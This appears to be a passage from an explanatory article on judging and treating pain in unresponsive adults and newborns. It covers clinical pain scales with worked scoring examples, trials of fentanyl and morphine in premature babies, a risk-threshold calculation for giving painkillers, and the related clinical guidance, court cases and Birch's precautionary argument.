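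The anticipation test for unresponsive adults may be stronger evidence, because it requires learning. Most of the minimally conscious patients whom Sangare and colleagues tested learned to pull away before the nail press, but no vegetative patient did so when there was a pause between the warning touch and the press. Similarly, in the tone and air-puff experiment, people learned across a gap only if they were aware of the order of events. This suggests that patients who learn across the pause are more likely to be aware, but failing to learn is little evidence that a patient is unaware, since the patient may have been too weak, drowsy or forgetful to respond.

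Farnsworth and Elwood's theory concerns why pain evolved in a species, not when it appears in an individual, so its argument that mussels lack pain because they don't need it doesn't extend to newborns or paralysed patients. Humans are a species that chooses among actions, and a baby could have the capacity for pain before it can make much use of it. A paralysed adult doesn't lose that capacity just by losing the ability to act on pain.

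A fairer test would use something the person can control, such as gaze in an adult, sucking in a newborn or imagined movement in a patient with covert awareness. A paralysed patient who consistently used a glance to delay a painful procedure, and stopped doing so when it no longer hurt, would show flexible avoidance without moving a limb. Researchers would still have to rule out simple learning of the kind seen in worms.

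## Assessing and treating pain without a report

Many patients who may be in pain can neither describe it nor control their movements well enough to show flexible avoidance. Doctors and nurses still have to decide whether to give them painkillers. They often start by scoring the patient's visible reactions on a standard scale, which measures how strongly the patient reacted but not what the patient felt. Painkillers might help, but they also carry risks. In one trial, a strong painkiller reduced complications in premature babies after surgery. In another, morphine left some premature babies needing help to breathe.

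### Scoring an unresponsive adult

The Nociception Coma Scale-Revised scores each of three kinds of response from 0 to 3, for a maximum total of 9.

| Points | Movement | Voice | Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | None |
| 1 | Abnormal posturing | Groaning | Reflex mouth movement or startle |
| 2 | Pulling the limb away | Other vocal sounds | Grimace |
| 3 | Localisation | Intelligible words | Crying |

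Chatelle, Majerus and colleagues (2012), in *A sensitive scale to assess nociceptive pain*, tested the scale on 27 vegetative and 37 minimally conscious patients. They watched each patient at rest for a minute, tapped both shoulders, and then pressed each middle fingernail with a device that measured the force. They increased the pressure until the patient reacted, and scored the best response in the ten seconds after each stimulus.

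Suppose a woman in a vegetative state scores 0 at rest and after the taps. When the examiner presses on her nail, she pulls her hand back (2 points), makes no sound (0) and moves her mouth reflexively (1), for a total of 3. If she has a breathing tube in her windpipe, the 0 for voice may mean only that she can't make a sound.

Whether 3 is a high score depends on the threshold. Chatelle and colleagues chose the one that best separated nail presses from taps. A threshold of 4 correctly identified 73% of the presses and wrongly included 3% of the taps. For vegetative patients alone, a threshold of 3 worked better. An earlier version of the scale also scored eye movements, but the researchers dropped that part because patients moved their eyes about as often after a tap as after a press.

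*Assessment of Nociception and Pain in Participants* (Chatelle, Hauger and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison with 85 patients and varied the order of the stimuli. This time the best threshold was 2, which caught 91% of the presses and wrongly included 12% of the taps. *Assessment and management of pain/nociception in patients with disorders of consciousness* describes a third threshold, 5, based on scans of brain metabolism. It misses many patients, and according to the review, people who score below it may still be suffering. The woman in the example meets a threshold of 2 or 3, but not 4 or 5.

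None of these thresholds separates people in pain from people who feel nothing. The thresholds of 2, 3 and 4 identify the stimulus, and the threshold of 5 identifies patients whose brains are more active. Someone with a complete spinal cord injury could score 2 just by pulling a foot away from pressure they did not feel.

In the 2018 study, patients with more signs of consciousness also scored higher on the nociception scale, with a correlation of 0.41. Much of this agreement comes from counting the same behaviour twice, because the study assessed consciousness with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, which gives points for many of the same movements and sounds. The movement parts of the two scales had a correlation of 0.98. The 0.41 correlation is therefore weak evidence that the nociception scale measures something closer to experience.

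Pressing on a nail may also miss what hurts a patient in daily life. Formisano, Aloisi and colleagues (2024), in *Nociception Coma Scale—Revised with Personalized Painful Stimulus Versus Standard Stimulation*, asked staff and relatives of 61 patients which kinds of handling seemed to cause discomfort. Common answers included opening a clenched hand or moving a stiff thumb. Patients generally scored higher during this handling than after a nail press, partly because the researchers had picked whichever handling consistently produced the highest score. The method is still useful for finding which parts of a patient's care need to change.

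Studies disagree about how consistently examiners use the scale. *Psychometric Properties of Pain Scales in Inpatient Settings* rates agreement between examiners on the original version as insufficient. *Reliability and Validation Study of the Spanish Translation* found good agreement between two observers who scored 207 people in intensive care with a version for patients with breathing tubes. Even perfect agreement between examiners would not show that the patient feels pain.

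### Scoring a newborn

The Premature Infant Pain Profile scores seven items from 0 to 3: five reactions and two facts about the baby. *Premature Infant Pain Profile* (1996) took possible signs of pain from clinical experts and earlier research, then tested them on four existing sets of data.

This table lists a hypothetical baby's reactions during the 30 seconds after a heel prick. The points follow the original version of the scale, which Santé Tropicale reproduces in French.

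| Reaction | What the observer records | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Rises by 16 beats a minute | 2 |
| Blood oxygen | Falls by 3% | 1 |
| Bulging brow | 30% of the time | 1 |
| Squeezed eyes | 20% of the time | 1 |
| Deepened fold beside the nose | 15% of the time | 1 |
| Total for reactions | | 6 |

The observer then adds points for the baby's age and for how awake the baby was before the prick. A full-term baby who was awake and active gets no extra points, so the total stays at 6. A baby of 29 weeks who was sleeping quietly gets 2 points for age and 3 for sleep, for a total of 11. According to *The effect of inhaling mother’s breast milk odor on the behavioral responses*, scores up to 6 indicate mild pain and scores from 7 to 12 moderate pain, so the same reaction is rated as mild pain in the first baby and moderate pain in the second.

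The scale gives younger and sleepier babies extra points because they tend to react less to the same procedure. This adjustment is reasonable if a weak reaction hides pain, but it would be wrong if the youngest babies feel less. The scale assumes that weak reactions hide pain, and its scores can't test that assumption.

The original version also gave points to babies who did not react at all, so the sleeping 29-week baby would have scored 5 without moving. A 2012 revision changed how observers add these points so that they no longer inflate a baby's score, as *The influence of skin-to-skin contact on Cortical Activity during Painful procedures* explains.

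Observers agree closely when they use the scale on newborns. *Laser Acupuncture at Large Intestine 4 Compared with Oral Glucose Administration* cites agreement of 0.93 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. That makes the scale useful for noticing a change in one baby, such as before and after staff adjust a tube. Comparing treatments is harder, because a treatment can change the reaction without changing the pain. Sugar solution lowers babies' scores but did not reduce their brain response to a heel prick in the London trial.

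Naujorks, Rosso and colleagues (2026) write in *Neonatal pain in a broader perspective* that repeated painful procedures can exhaust a baby's stress response, so the baby may show fewer signs of pain. A low pain score could then mean that the baby is comfortable or that it has stopped reacting.

### Surgery without anaesthesia

Until the 1980s, many newborns had surgery with little or no pain relief. Doctors often believed that a newborn's brain was too immature to feel or remember pain. They also feared that anaesthetics and opioids would stop a sick baby's breathing or make its blood pressure collapse. A common method combined nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic, with a drug that paralysed the muscles. The baby could not cry or pull away, so the surgeon saw no sign of distress.

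Parents often did not know that doctors had operated on their babies without anaesthetic. In the United States, Jill Lawson learned that her premature son, Jeffrey, had received a paralysing drug but no anaesthetic during surgery in 1985. Her campaign brought the practice to wide public attention the following year.

In 1987, Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green published *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* in the Lancet. All 16 babies needed an operation to close a blood vessel near the heart that normally closes by itself after birth. All received nitrous oxide and a paralysing drug, and eight, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a strong opioid.

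The babies who did not receive fentanyl had much larger rises in adrenaline and other stress hormones, and in blood sugar. Over the next few days they broke down more muscle protein and had more problems with circulation and metabolism. Preventing the stress response seemed to help babies recover, although a trial of 16 babies can't show how large the benefit was.

A surge of stress hormones doesn't prove that the babies felt pain. Nociceptive signals can raise heart rate and blood pressure even in brain-dead organ donors. But the trial gave doctors a reason to use fentanyl even if the babies felt nothing, because untreated nociception may harm a baby's body.

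In 1992, Anand and Hickey found further support in a trial of 45 newborns who had heart surgery. Four of the 15 who received a lighter anaesthetic with morphine died afterwards, compared with none of the 30 who received high doses of sufentanil, another opioid. Four deaths are too few to estimate the benefit precisely, but the result was the opposite of what doctors had feared from strong opioids.

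In 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised doctors to give newborns anaesthesia during surgery and not to withhold it solely because of a baby's age or the apparent immaturity of its cortex. Doctors could follow this advice without first agreeing on when felt pain begins.

A similar argument applies to adults with brain injuries. Contrada and colleagues say that uncontrolled pain can worsen muscle stiffness, set off episodes of racing heart and high blood pressure, and delay recovery. Naujorks and colleagues link repeated untreated pain in newborns to slower growth and changes in brain development. The evidence for these long-term effects in newborns is weaker than that from the surgical trials, because the sickest babies also have the most procedures, so illness may explain some of the effects.

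### The morphine trial

Doctors can't simply give every baby a strong painkiller, because treatment has risks too. In the Poppi trial (Hartley, Moultrie and colleagues, 2018), researchers gave premature babies in Oxford a single oral dose of morphine or a placebo about an hour before a heel prick and an eye examination. The examination checks for an eye disease common in very premature babies, and most babies react to it strongly.

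The researchers stopped the trial early, after enrolling only 31 babies. Three of the 15 who received morphine needed extra help with breathing over the following day, and none of those who received the placebo did. There was also no sign that the morphine had worked. The average score on the revised pain profile after the eye examination was 11.1 with morphine and 10.5 with placebo, and the brain response to the heel prick was no smaller with morphine.

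A trial this small can't rule out a modest benefit. Morphine might also have made the examination less unpleasant without changing the babies' facial expressions or the brain wave that the researchers measured. But the breathing problems were serious, and a benefit that nobody could detect was not a good reason to continue.

The trials of fentanyl and morphine don't contradict each other. The babies in the 1987 fentanyl trial were paralysed and on ventilators, so a drug that slows breathing was much less dangerous. Their surgery was also far more damaging than a heel prick. The babies given morphine in the Oxford trial were breathing for themselves before a short procedure. Doctors therefore can't assume that a painkiller worth using during surgery is also worth using for a blood test.

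Local treatments avoid much of this problem. Green (2018) reports in *Measuring pain in the newborn infant* that numbing the skin reduced babies' brain response to a noxious stimulus. A drug that stops the signal at the skin should reduce pain whether felt pain depends on the cortex or the brainstem, and it doesn't slow breathing as an opioid can.

### When is a drug worth its risks?

A simple calculation shows how the probability of pain affects the decision. A drug is worth giving if the pain it is likely to prevent outweighs the harm it is likely to cause. The probability at which the two balance is:

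threshold = (chance of a complication × harm of the complication) ÷ (severity of the pain if felt × share of it the drug relieves)

Suppose a procedure would cause 10 points of suffering if the patient can feel it, and the drug would relieve 60% of that, or 6 points. The drug causes a breathing complication in 2% of patients, and the doctor counts each complication as 60 points of harm, so the expected harm is 1.2 points. The drug is therefore worth giving if the chance that the patient feels pain is above 20% (1.2 ÷ 6). The next table varies these invented figures one at a time.

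| Situation | Pain if felt | Share relieved | Chance of complication | Give the drug if the chance of felt pain is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 60% | 2% | 20% |
| Major surgery | 50 | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| Mild discomfort | 3 | 60% | 2% | 67% |
| Drug that barely works | 10 | 10% | 2% | Never worth giving |
| Drug with a high risk | 10 | 60% | 20% | Never worth giving |
| Low-risk local anaesthetic | 10 | 60% | 0.1% | 1% |

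Doctors can often agree on treatment without agreeing about consciousness. If one doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that a patient feels pain and another thinks it is 70%, they would disagree in the starting example, but both would give the drug during major surgery and use the local anaesthetic, and neither would use the high-risk drug.

The drug's other effects can matter as much as the probability of pain. If it also prevents 1 point of physical harm, the threshold in the starting example falls from 20% to about 3%. If it prevents more than 1.2 points, as fentanyl might during surgery, the doctor should give it even to a patient who certainly feels nothing. If instead it sedates an adult who might be recovering awareness, and the doctor counts the sedation as a certain loss of 2 points, the threshold rises from 20% to 53%.

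A doctor using the formula still has to judge how bad an hour of pain is compared with a breathing complication, and reasonable people will choose different numbers. The formula does help them see whether they disagree about the patient's consciousness, the drug's effects or how much each harm matters.

### What clinicians believe and do

Most of the doctors in the European survey of health workers thought that vegetative patients can feel pain, but later articles have not always reported this correctly. Riganello, Macrì and colleagues (2016) write in *Pain Perception in Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome* that 54% of the doctors thought such patients feel no pain. In the original report, *Different beliefs about pain perception in the vegetative and minimally conscious states* (Demertzi, Schnakers and Ledoux, 2009), 56% of the doctors answered that these patients can feel pain, so at most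 44% could have thought they cannot.

About 64% of religious respondents thought that vegetative patients can feel pain, compared with 52% of the others, and older staff were also more likely to think so. A patient's chance of receiving painkillers may therefore depend partly on who is on duty.

Beliefs about whether vegetative patients feel pain are also linked to views on ending treatment. Demertzi, Racine and colleagues (2012), in *Pain Perception in Disorders of Consciousness*, analysed answers from 2,259 professionals. Of those who thought vegetative patients feel no pain, 77% accepted withdrawing artificial feeding and fluids from patients who had been vegetative for a long time, compared with 59% of those who thought the patients do feel pain. Some in the second group may have feared that withdrawal itself would hurt. Religion could also explain part of the link, since religious respondents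 were more likely to believe that these patients feel pain and less likely to accept withdrawal.

Wade and Hanrahan recommend that staff look for the cause of any pain behaviour and treat it. Even for patients who show no such behaviour, staff should keep noxious procedures to a minimum and give painkillers beforehand where appropriate. They also advise staff to prepare for the distress that families may feel on hearing that the patient might be in pain.

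Contrada and colleagues suggest that staff first remove causes of pain that don't require drugs, such as an awkward position or a blocked urinary catheter. If a drug is necessary, they suggest matching it to the likely kind of pain and comparing the patient's reactions before and after. For pain from tissue damage, they suggest starting with drugs such as paracetamol and using opioids only if needed, because sedation can interfere with later tests of awareness.

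Doctors who anaesthetise children with hydranencephaly have very little research to guide them. Tovar and Thoeny found only one earlier report, from 1974, in which an infant received the anaesthetic ketamine. They describe a boy who had general anaesthesia for a scan at 5 months, a feeding-tube insertion at 22 months and throat surgery ten months later. He received morphine during the feeding-tube operation and fentanyl during the throat surgery.

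His vocal cords clamped shut twice, once as he was waking after the scan and once as doctors tried to insert a breathing tube before the throat surgery. The second time, his oxygen level and heart rate fell until doctors gave him emergency drugs. Tovar and Thoeny mainly advise on positioning the child's large head, protecting the airway and choosing short-acting drugs. Even if a child like this feels nothing, there are reasons to anaesthetise him, because surgeons need him to keep still and noxious signals can still disturb his heart and breathing, but his anaesthetist also has more reason than usual to worry about the drugs.

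### Guidance and the courts

The Royal College of Physicians' 2020 national guidelines for the UK cover disorders of consciousness that last at least four weeks after a sudden brain injury. They class groaning and grimacing as automatic behaviours but include a chart for recording possible signs of pain. This is consistent if doctors allow that a patient may be in pain without taking a grimace as proof of awareness.

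Demertzi and colleagues point out that the American task force of 1994 ruled out pain in the vegetative state and so made no recommendations for treating it. The Royal College of Physicians, however, recommended sedatives after doctors withdraw life-sustaining treatment, in case the patient could suffer. A dying patient's care could therefore depend on which guidance the hospital followed.

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires decisions made for adults who can't decide for themselves to be in their best interests. Since a Supreme Court judgment in 2018, doctors have not needed a court's approval to withdraw artificial feeding and fluids if they follow the law and professional guidance and everyone agrees about the patient's best interests. Disputes still go to the Court of Protection.

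Wade and Hanrahan report that possible pain influenced the court's decision in May 2024 about a patient known as PC, whose case went to the Court of Appeal that July. They cite judgments from October 2024 and January 2025 as other cases influenced by similar arguments about pain and the burden of care. Judges can therefore give weight to possible pain without deciding for certain that the patient feels it.

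Possible pain can count against prolonging life, but Riganello and colleagues also see it as a reason for caution about ending treatment, because withdrawing fluids might cause pain. They cite research in which dehydration increased healthy people's brain activity in regions associated with pain. This is weak evidence about what a dying patient feels, because those regions respond to many things besides pain. Sedatives and painkillers could also reduce any suffering during withdrawal, so the argument supports good palliative care more strongly than it supports never withdrawing fluids.

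### Birch's case for precaution

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) that people should not wait for certainty before protecting a being that might suffer. He calls a being a "sentience candidate" if the evidence supports a realistic possibility that it can feel and is good enough to identify risks to its welfare and ways to reduce them. In his view, the history of newborn surgery shows what can happen when doctors demand proof first. He also thinks that doctors planning care for patients with prolonged disorders of consciousness should assume these patients can have experiences.

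This argument requires experts to accept only that the possibility is realistic, not to agree on its probability. Many of them can accept this while disagreeing about whether feeling depends on the cortex. Birch concludes that precautions should be proportionate to the risk, not that people should take every possible precaution, and wants panels of ordinary citizens, informed by experts, to help judge what is proportionate.

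One objection to precaution is that it gives no clear direction when both treating and not treating could harm the patient. In the Oxford trial, someone could have given the babies morphine as a precaution against pain or withheld it as a precaution against breathing problems. Assuming that the babies could feel would not have settled which risk was worse.

Birch can answer that a risky drug with no proven benefit is not a proportionate precaution. That is a good answer for the morphine trial, but it depends on judgments about how well the drug works and how much harm it does. In closer cases, such as the starting example in the calculation above, a doctor also needs a rough idea of how likely the patient is to feel pain. A "realistic possibility" could mean 5% or 60%, and in that example the drug would be worth giving only at the higher figure.

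Birch's argument is more useful when protecting the patient has few drawbacks. Staff can combine blood tests, numb the skin, reposition a stiff limb or unblock a catheter without first estimating how likely the patient is to feel pain.
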